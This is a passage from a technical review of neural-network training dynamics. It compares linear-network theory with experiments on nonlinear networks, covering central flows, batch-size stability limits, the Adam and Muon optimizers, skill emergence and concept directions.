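In practice, several eigenvalues often sit at the limit together, and their oscillations interact in complicated ways. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, avoid following them individually. They average over the oscillations and derive a smooth equation for the average path, the central flow. With one eigenvalue at the limit and time measured in steps, it is

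dθ/dt = −η [gradient of the loss + ½σ²(gradient of S)]

where θ stands for all the weights and σ² is the average of x². Only one value of σ² keeps the sharpness exactly at 2/η, and that is 2α/β, the level at which the two forces in the previous equations cancel. Below the limit σ² is zero and the central flow is ordinary gradient flow. With several eigenvalues at the limit, a covariance matrix of the oscillations replaces σ².

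The learning rate sets the speed of training and also limits how sharp a region the weights can enter. The loss along the central flow never rises. The measured loss is higher by about σ²/η on average, because the weights bounce between the walls of a valley while the central flow runs near its floor. The penalty on squared gradients that Geiping and colleagues used to imitate SGD does not capture this effect. Adding such a penalty to gradient flow improved it slightly when sharpness was below the limit, but failed at the edge of stability.

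Cohen and colleagues tested the central flow on six architectures, including a ResNet, a vision transformer and a language-style transformer, using small datasets. In their plots, the central flow generally stays close to the real weights, while gradient flow moves steadily away from them. The central flow also predicts the average loss and the size of the oscillations. Its error accumulates faster at higher learning rates. In one convolutional network, the predicted output for a test image differed visibly from the real output at the largest learning rates, although the predicted loss curves still matched.

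The central flow is usually a better approximation for squared loss than for cross-entropy, and it gets worse as the activation changes from the smooth GELU to ReLU. At very high learning rates, real training can diverge while the central flow continues smoothly. The derivation is informal, so the main support for the central flow comes from these experiments. *Edge Flow* (2026) proposes a continuous-time model that retains more detail, including the individual loss spikes and swings in sharpness.

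### How batch size changes the limit

Small batches can make training unstable at a lower sharpness. Near a minimum without label noise, each batch has its own curvature, with average S and variance V/B. The average squared distance from the minimum shrinks only if

(1 − ηS)² + η²V/B < 1

In the one-unit network with normally distributed inputs, V is 2S², and the limit becomes

η < 2 / (S(1 + 2/B))

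With one example per batch, the largest stable learning rate is a third of the full-batch value. It is 80% of that value with eight examples and 98% with 128. If the inputs are always +1 or −1, every batch has the same curvature and the limit doesn't depend on batch size.

In practical networks trained with SGD, Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that the sharpness does not always settle at a fixed value. Smaller batches and larger steps do lead to lower sharpness, and the model of Yoo and colleagues shows the same trend. Part of the reason lies in the imbalance between layers. If u is the list of first-layer weights, v the second-layer weight and g the batch gradient with respect to the linear map they compute, one step changes ‖u‖² − v² by

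η²(v²‖g‖² − (u·g)²)

Noise makes g larger. In the example y = x₁ + 5x₂, label noise would slowly lower v² from 5.1 to about 1.1 and the sharpness from 5.3 to about 2. This happens even when the learning rate is far below the stability limit. Whether the sharpness falls or rises depends on the data. With several whitened inputs, a balanced network is already as flat as possible, and the same process makes it sharper.

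No central flow exists yet for SGD. Cohen and colleagues say it is unclear whether SGD oscillates around any deterministic path, though an equation might still predict the loss or the network's outputs.

### Adam and Muon

Practitioners train many models, including most language models, with Adam or the newer optimizer Muon instead of plain SGD. Both optimizers change the relative size of updates along different directions, which matters for stepwise learning because its order comes from unequal growth rates.

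The central-flow paper analyses RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. RMSProp divides the gradient by its recent size, so its effective steps get longer as the gradients shrink. It therefore reaches an edge of stability even on a quadratic loss, where gradient descent does not. The relevant sharpness is that of the rescaled problem. The central flow for RMSProp is somewhat less accurate than the one for gradient descent.

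Muon works on whole weight matrices. It takes the singular value decomposition of the update (approximately, to save time), keeps the directions, and sets all the nonzero strengths to 1. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, analyse a simplified version without momentum, building on work by Vasudeva and colleagues. In an aligned two-layer linear network, the two lengths of every unfinished mode grow at the same constant speed:

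da/dt = 1, db/dt = 1, so w ≈ t²

A mode of strength s finishes at t = √s. In the worked example, the weak mode finishes at t = 1 and the strong one at t = 1.73, the reverse of the order under gradient flow. There is also no plateau, because the update doesn't shrink near a saddle. For the same reason, the simplified optimizer enlarges the small errors that remain at the end of training, and the weights keep oscillating.

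Dragutinović and colleagues then tested the full optimizer on nonlinear networks. They trained a convolutional network on handwritten digits with an added pixel whose position also indicated the digit. With SGD, the network relied mainly on the digit's shape for much of training, while with Muon it started using both clues earlier. On digits without the pixel, SGD gave better results if the training pixel had been faint, and Muon gave better results if the pixel had been bright enough for SGD to learn it first. Earlier work, including a 2025 comparison of Adam and SGD by Vasudeva and colleagues, had argued that SGD's bias toward simple features is a disadvantage when misleading clues are present.

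Learning everything at once can also prevent a network from finding structure that several tasks share. In another experiment, a two-layer transformer learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. When trained with SGD, it could also count in steps of −2 nearly as well as in steps of 2, but when trained with Muon it could not. SGD had concentrated the computation in one attention head, whereas Muon had used the heads more equally. The researchers' theory predicts this difference, because in a simplified attention model gradient flow learns one head at a time and a simplified version of Muon learns them together.

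The experiments used small networks on tasks designed to expose the difference, and the paper leaves open what happens in large language models. But the results are good evidence that the order of learning depends on the optimizer as well as on the network and the data. Stepwise learning in a linear network under gradient flow is therefore a poor guide to how a network trained with Muon learns, even where the activations have little effect.

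Less is known about the order under Adam. If its running averages cover only a few steps, Adam moves every weight by roughly η per step, whatever the size of the gradient. In a diagonal linear network this again gives w ≈ t², so weak coefficients finish first. In a fully connected linear network, each weight usually contributes to several modes, and the strongest unfinished mode tends to determine the sign of the weight's gradient. Adam may therefore keep some of the original order in these networks, depending on how the modes align with the individual weights.

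## Tests on trained nonlinear networks

An ordinary network breaks several assumptions of the linear theory at once. If it agrees with a linear prediction, the prediction holds even though those assumptions fail. If it disagrees, the experiment alone doesn't show which broken assumption is responsible. Researchers have compared the order in which networks learn, their whole learning curves, and the behaviour of trained networks with and without their activations.

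### What networks learn first

A network and a linear classifier can both be right on 75% of images without being right on the same ones, so equal accuracy is weak evidence that a network has learned a linear rule. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, used a stricter measure. Let F be the network's prediction, L the linear classifier's prediction and Y the true label. The mutual information I(F; Y) is the number of bits that F reveals about Y, and I(F; Y | L) is the number it still reveals to someone who already knows L. The difference

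I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L)

is the part of the network's performance that the linear classifier explains. Take two classifiers that are each right 75% of the time on balanced labels. If they always agree, the explained share is 100%. If their errors are independent, it is 24%.

The experiments used convolutional networks on three binary image classification tasks, such as telling animals from objects, and fully connected networks on a synthetic task. All were trained with plain SGD, a small learning rate and standard initialization. Until a network caught up with the linear classifier, the linear classifier explained most of the network's performance. On the task of separating the first five classes of CIFAR-10 from the last five, it explained 80% of the network's performance at the point where the network caught up, compared with 31% for a random classifier with the same amount of information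 about the labels. As the network improved further, the amount explained by the linear classifier stayed roughly constant, so the network kept the linear rule and added to it.

The 80% figure may be slightly inflated, because several linear classifiers do equally well on that task and Nakkiran and colleagues picked the one that best matched the network. The synthetic task is also easier than it looks, because its inputs are normally distributed around zero and its target, the sign of w·x + sin(w′·x), is an odd function. On such data, a two-layer ReLU network without biases can follow the linear equations exactly.

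The finding is about the learned function and doesn't identify a mechanism. Small weights, a strong linear signal in the target, and bias terms can each make early training look linear.

Hacohen and Weinshall (2022), in *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models*, made a more specific prediction about order. The principal components of a dataset are perpendicular directions sorted by how much the inputs vary along them. In a one-layer linear model whose inputs have variance d along a component, the coefficient w of that component obeys

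dw/dt = d(w* − w)

where w* is its best value, so it gets halfway from zero at t = ln 2/d. They prove that a wide deep linear network with ordinary starting weights at first trains like this model, only L times as fast. If one component has 100 times the variance of another, the network learns it 100 times as fast, whatever the labels are.

The solution of Saxe and colleagues assumes whitened inputs, which have equal variances, so it can't show this effect. The effect also differs from stepwise learning, because the order of learning comes from the inputs rather than from feedback between layers. Ordinary linear regression has the same order. Agreement with this prediction is therefore weak evidence that the layers of a nonlinear network interact as they do in a deep linear one.

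Hacohen and Weinshall scored each image by the fraction of correct classifications across all networks in an ensemble and all passes through the data. A high score means the networks learned the image early. The scores from linear and convolutional networks had a correlation of 0.85. For cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, they also counted the principal components that a linear classifier needs to classify each image correctly. This count had a correlation of −0.93 with the scores from 100 convolutional networks. A correlation this strong needs only about ten data points to reach the reported p-value of below 10⁻⁴, so it may have been computed from averages over groups of images.

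These correlations could arise simply because some images are easy for any classifier. Two interventions go further.

- Whitening the images gives every component the same variance. Without whitening, two collections of linear networks learn images in nearly the same order, and whitening destroys most of this consistency. For VGG-19, a deep convolutional network, the consistency fell much less overall, but it fell by half among the fifth of the images learned fastest.
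- Changing the labels controls which components matter. They relabelled the images so that a linear rule on the first 10, 50 or 500 components separated the classes perfectly. Convolutional networks learned fastest with 10 components and slowest with 500, even when they started from shuffled labels.

The whitening result supports a causal role for input variance early in training and shows that something else determines most of the learning order later. Whitening also amplifies fine detail and noise, so it doesn't fully isolate the effect of variance. The relabelling result has a simpler explanation, which is that almost any learner finds a rule that uses 10 numbers easier than one that uses 500. A rule that uses 10 low-variance components would have been a better comparison.

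Both research groups slowed training to see these effects. Hacohen and Weinshall note that without this slowing, their nonlinear networks reach the accuracy of linear models within one or two passes through the data. At ordinary learning rates, linear theory therefore predicts the order only briefly.

### Learning curves and transfer between tasks

*An Analytic Theory of Generalization Dynamics and Transfer Learning* (Lampinen and Ganguli, 2018) derives full curves of the training error and the error on new data for deep linear networks, which contain more information than the order of learning alone. A "teacher" map with a few modes produces the targets, random noise corrupts them, and a "student" network trains on the result by full-batch gradient descent.

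Suppose there are 100 perpendicular training inputs of length one and 50 outputs, and the teacher has one mode of strength 3. The noise adds modes with strengths between about 0.29 and 1.71. It also raises the strength of the teacher's mode to 3.25 and rotates its directions slightly. If the student starts at 0.001, the logistic formula gives half-learning times of t = 1.24 for the teacher's mode and t = 2.18 for the strongest noise mode. Stopping training between these times gives a test error of about 0.16, where 1 is the error of a network that always outputs zero. If training continues until the student fits all the noise, the test error rises to 5.6.

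Lampinen and Ganguli repeated the simulations with students that had one or three leaky ReLU hidden layers. The curves had the same stages: early drops, a plateau when the signal was strong, then overfitting. However, the nonlinear students began to overfit earlier, especially the deeper ones. Lampinen and Ganguli suggested, but did not test, that noise can "stow away" on a strong mode that a nonlinear network has already learned, which can't happen between perpendicular modes in a linear network. The agreement on the early stages is unsurprising, because the teacher was linear and about half or more of a leaky ReLU's response is linear.

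Their second prediction concerns transfer, the change in test error on task A when the network learns task B at the same time. For linear networks, transfer depends on the strengths of the two tasks and on how closely their input directions match, but not on their output directions. In the example above, noise hides a single task if its strength is below 0.84, so neither of two tasks of strength 0.8 can be learned alone. If they use the same input direction, the combined map has one mode of strength 0.8 × √2 = 1.13. The threshold for the combined problem is 1, because the number of outputs has doubled. The mode is above this threshold, so both tasks become learnable.

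The nonlinear test used leaky ReLU in both the teachers and the students, with four hidden units in each teacher. As in the linear theory, weak tasks gained from well-aligned partners, moderately strong tasks suffered from badly aligned ones, and very strong tasks hardly changed. This is a better test than the learning curves because the targets were nonlinear and the theory could have got the direction of the effect wrong. But the agreement is only qualitative. For instance, a weak task benefited most clearly from a moderately stronger partner in the nonlinear networks, while in the linear theory a very strong partner helps most.

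### Predicting when skills appear

In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) predicted the timing of learning curves as well as their shape. Their networks learn five skills. Each skill is to compute the parity of three particular bits out of 32 (their product, if the bits are written as ±1). Extra inputs indicate which skill an example calls for. Skill k appears with frequency proportional to k^(−1.6), so the first skill makes up 59% of the examples and the fifth 4.5%.

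The model that they solve is

f = Σ aₖbₖgₖ

where the function gₖ already computes skill k and is zero on examples of other skills. With small, equal starting weights, the strength of each skill follows the logistic equation at a speed proportional to its frequency. A real network has to discover gₖ first. They account for this by slowing the model down by a constant factor, which they set by training a network on one skill alone. The factor was 22.

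With that constant fixed, the model makes definite predictions for all five skills. The times below follow from the frequencies.

| Skill | Share of examples | Predicted time, relative to skill 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 3.0 |
| 3 | 10% | 5.8 |
| 4 | 6.5% | 9.2 |
| 5 | 4.5% | 13.1 |

In one paper, a model with the equations of a linear network predicted the sudden rise of each later skill in two-layer networks with 1,000 hidden units trained by SGD. The paper reports an equivalent result for a transformer. This is one of the few cases where such a model makes quantitative predictions for a nonlinear network that has to learn nonlinear features.

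However, the model avoids most of the difficulty because it is given the functions gₖ. It is linear only in these features, which the real network needs its nonlinear activations to build. A deep linear network that receives the raw bits learns none of these skills, just as it learns nothing about exclusive-or.

The timing also doesn't show that feedback between two layers drives the growth of the skills. Suppose each skill uses its own weights in the network. The loss is then a sum of five separate losses, each multiplied by the frequency of its skill. Under gradient flow, each skill goes through the same history at a speed proportional to its frequency, whatever that history is. Any architecture and any way of discovering features would therefore produce the ratios in the table, so the ratios are evidence only that the skills don't interfere. The shape of the curves is a better test of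 feedback, because changing the constant stretches the whole curve in time but doesn't change the length of the delay relative to the length of the rise.

A single constant can work only if all the skills are equally hard to discover. The conjecture of Abbe and colleagues implies that, with 32 bits to search, a four-bit skill takes about 32 times as long to discover as a three-bit skill of the same frequency. A constant fitted to the three-bit skill would therefore be far off for the four-bit skill. Mixing skills of different sizes would be a simple way to test where the prediction fails.

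Giving the model ready-made features matters even more when data are limited, because the model can then learn a skill from one example. Real networks need many examples, so Nam and colleagues had to replace each feature gₖ with a set of simpler functions. The number of functions in the set determines how many examples the model needs.

In their 2025 position paper, Nam and colleagues defend the ready-made features by arguing that skills with very different frequencies emerge at different times. The network then learns them nearly one at a time, so it is reasonable to treat them as separate. This is a good defence of the assumption that the skills don't interfere, but it doesn't explain how the network finds the three relevant bits or why finding them slows learning by a factor of 22.

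### Checking balance directly

A matching curve doesn't show that the mechanism is the same, so it helps to measure an intermediate step such as balance. In *Layer Dynamics of Linearised Neural Nets*, Basu, Mukherjee and Vasudevan (2019) tracked the size of each layer's weights during training. In linear networks trained on synthetic data, the weights in every layer grew at the same rate, as the theory predicts. In a ReLU network with 100 units per hidden layer, trained on handwritten digits, they grew at different rates for about the first 1,600 steps. Later, the weights in layers 4 to 6 grew at similar rates.

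Basu and colleagues attribute the early difference to the activation, because different examples activate different units. This breaks the full matrix law, but by Rawal and DeWeese's identity, the total sizes of neighbouring ReLU layers stay balanced under gradient flow without biases. So something else must explain the difference in total size. Finite steps, random batches or biases could contribute.

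The choice of measure could also explain why the layers appeared to grow by different amounts, because the plot shows their sizes and not their squared sizes. If the squared sizes of two layers start at 100 and 20 and both grow by 20, the sizes themselves grow by 0.95 and 1.85. The experiment is a useful warning against assuming that the activation caused the difference, since the data and the loss changed too and the activation was probably not the cause.

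### Replacing activations after training

Another approach is to train a network normally, remove its activations and see what breaks. Lin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Network dynamics-based framework for understanding deep neural networks*, did this with a tanh network of 2,048 hidden units that classifies handwritten digits:

1. Train the tanh network.
2. Keep all its weights and replace tanh(z) with z, without further training.
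3. Measure the accuracy of the altered network on new images.
4. Train a separate linear network of the same size from scratch and compare all three accuracies.

The curves for the tanh network, the altered network and the separately trained linear network coincided early in training, and also at the end of training when the training set was small. The altered and linear networks then fell behind the tanh network at the same point.

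Replacing the activation shows whether the trained network relies on its nonlinearity, but training could be very nonlinear and still end at a nearly linear solution. The separately trained network shows whether linear training leads to the same accuracy. The agreement between these two comparisons is more convincing than either alone. The evidence would be stronger if Lin and colleagues had compared individual predictions, as Nakkiran and colleagues did, because two networks can be equally accurate but make different errors.

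A drop in accuracy after tanh is replaced with the identity function is harder to interpret than no drop. The replacement barely changes the output of a unit whose input sum is 0.1, but a unit whose input sum is 3 now outputs 3 instead of 0.995. The later weights have never received such large values, so accuracy could fall because the scale is wrong, even if a well-chosen linear function would have worked. Replacing tanh with the best straight-line fit for each unit would separate the effect of wrong scale from the effect of losing the nonlinearity.

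They also replaced only the later activations in ReLU networks with 10 and 23 layers. This lowered the accuracy when the replacement started at an early layer, but made almost no difference when it started beyond a certain depth, so the last layers were effectively linear. Earlier work by Bantzis and colleagues and by Jacot and colleagues also found that later layers behave more linearly.

### A linear theory of concept directions

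Many methods for interpreting and steering language models assume that a concept corresponds to a fixed direction in the space of hidden features. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) derived how such directions form in a linear network, then tested how activation functions affect them.

Consider red and blue squares and circles. Subtracting the average features of red circles from those of red squares gives a shape direction, and the blue objects give another. Call the part that the two have in common S and the part in which they differ I, so that the directions are S + I and S − I. If S and I are perpendicular, the cosine of the angle between the two directions is

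α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν), with ν = ‖I‖²/‖S‖²

When α is 1, shape has the same direction for both colours. The component I is the exclusive-or of shape and colour.

The theory assumes two layers, a penalty on the output weights, and output weights that are always at their best values for the current features. Let λ be the squared size of a component in the features, p its squared size in the inputs and q its squared size in the targets. If 1/γ is the strength of the penalty, then

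dλ/dt = 2γpqλ/(1 + γλ)²

While λ is small, it grows exponentially at the rate 2γpq. If S has the larger product pq, it pulls far ahead of I and α approaches 1, in the same way that a strong mode pulls ahead of a weak one. Once λ is large, the equation becomes d(λ²)/dt = 4pq/γ, so the squares of the two components grow in proportion to their values of pq. The final ratio is therefore

ν = √(ν_inputs × ν_targets)

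With ν = 0.39 in the inputs and 0.08 in the targets, α ends at 0.70. Starting from smaller weights brings α closer to 1 during training before it falls back. More layers give the targets more influence, and with eight hidden layers α ends at 0.83.

Yang and colleagues checked these trends on small ResNets that classified images of coloured cubes and spheres. They trained the networks on random batches of 128 images with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. Over 20 runs per setting, the highest α during training fell as the starting weights grew, and the final α rose with depth and from layer to layer. All three trends went in the direction predicted by the theory, although the networks did not meet most of its assumptions.

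They also extended the theory to very wide two-layer networks with activations. With the error function, which is S-shaped like tanh, the results stay close to the linear ones. With ReLU they don't. If the targets contain no exclusive-or component, a linear network always reaches α = 1 in the end. For leaky ReLU with slope ω on negative inputs, and equally strong shape and colour components, this happens only if

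ν_inputs ≤ ((1 + ω)/(1 − ω))²

The limit is 1 for ordinary ReLU and 9 for ω = 0.5, and it grows without bound as ω approaches 1. Above the limit, the inputs keep their influence even when the targets are perfectly clean.

### Removing GELU from open models

One result of the extended theory is that passing features through the error function or leaky ReLU never brings concept directions closer together, and usually moves them apart. Yang and colleagues tested this on two trained transformers that use GELU, an activation their proof doesn't cover. Their procedure, local GELU ablation, changes one layer at a time:

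1. Run the model and measure α in the features that leave a given layer.
2. In that layer's fully connected part, replace GELU with the identity.
3. Run the same inputs through the altered model and measure α again.
4. Restore GELU before testing another layer.

In all 24 layers of the image model DINOv3, the replacement either raised α for shape or left it unchanged. In the language model Gemma 4 E2B, the replacement was made only in the last layer. The concepts were 18 translation directions, such as English to Spanish, with 80 word pairs each, and α was the average cosine between the pairs' difference vectors. It rose for all 18, from 0.207 to 0.242 on average.

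They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the features, on half of the pairs to tell the two languages apart. On the other half, its average accuracy rose from 94.4% to 95.3%. Each test has 80 words, so the average gain was less than one word per concept. The only decline, for French to Spanish, was one word.

The effect on α is consistent, but the theory may not explain it. The law compares features immediately before and after an activation, but the experiment measures them later, after another weight matrix and after the layer has added its result to its input. Replacing GELU also changes the size of that result relative to the input, which could change α by itself. Scaling the result by different amounts while keeping GELU would test this.

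The experiment confirms the predicted direction of activations' effect on features at one moment, but it doesn't show that these models trained like linear networks. Alignment and probe accuracy also don't measure whether the altered layer becomes worse at its original task, which can happen even as a concept direction becomes cleaner.

### Changing one ingredient at a time

A stronger test would start from a linear network in a setting where the theory gives a numerical prediction, then vary the activation, batch size and step size separately. Leaky ReLU is convenient for this because its slope for negative inputs can be lowered gradually from 1 (linear) to 0 (ReLU). The earlier formulas predict the effect of each change for a simple two-layer network with one output, whitened and normally distributed inputs, a target of strength 3 and a starting strength of 0.001.

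| Change from the linear network under gradient flow | Predicted half-learning time |
|---|---|
| None | 1.33 |
| Leaky ReLU with slope 0.5 | 1.78 |
| ReLU | 2.67 |
| Full-batch steps of η = 0.1 | 1.48 |
| One example per step, η = 0.005 | about 1.36, with a spread of 0.12 between runs |

Agreement would be expected in this case, since the data are symmetric and the starting weights are small. It would be more informative to repeat the grid with asymmetric data, biases and ordinary starting weights, and see which row fails first. Varying activations and noise together would also test whether they act independently. If they do, their effects on the logarithm of the time should roughly add up. The experimenter should also record the balance between layers, so that a correct time with the wrong mechanism doesn't count as a success.

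Existing experiments cover parts of this grid. For leaky ReLU with slope 0.5, Yang and colleagues' theory predicts a final α of 0.653, compared with 0.607 from the linear formula. In their simulation, a network of 512 units followed the leaky ReLU curve. This tests the effect of changing the activation quantitatively, but without minibatch noise and on data built to satisfy the theory. Vyas and colleagues lowered the noise by changing the batch size, but kept the activations the same.

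Lin and colleagues come closest to testing the factors together. They trained ten-layer networks on handwritten digits with and without ReLU, and varied the learning rate under SGD and the batch size under Adam.

| Training | Accuracy with ReLU | Accuracy without activations |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, η = 0.03 | 97.14% | 92.37% |
| SGD, η = 0.37 | 97.89% | not reported |
| Adam, all 60,000 images per step | 98.26% | 92.46% |
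| Adam, 20,000 images per step | 98.29% | not reported |

Removing the activations lowered accuracy by about five or six points, while the other changes made less than one point of difference. The experiments also tracked how strongly the weights in each layer lined up with the classes. In the ReLU network at η = 0.03, this alignment was at first stronger in the early layers and later stronger in the deep ones. In the linear network at the same learning rate, it was stronger in the deep layers from the start. The ReLU network at η = 0.37 also skipped the first stage, so the activation alone does not produce it.

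By the end of training at η = 0.03, the ReLU and linear networks had almost the same alignment in every layer, although their accuracies differed by nearly five percentage points. Networks can therefore match closely in one internal measurement and still differ greatly in what they compute. The missing linear runs would show whether the learning rate and batch size have the same effects without nonlinear activations. Gradients computed on batches of 20,000 images also have little noise, so a useful version of the experiment would have to include batches of a hundred or fewer.
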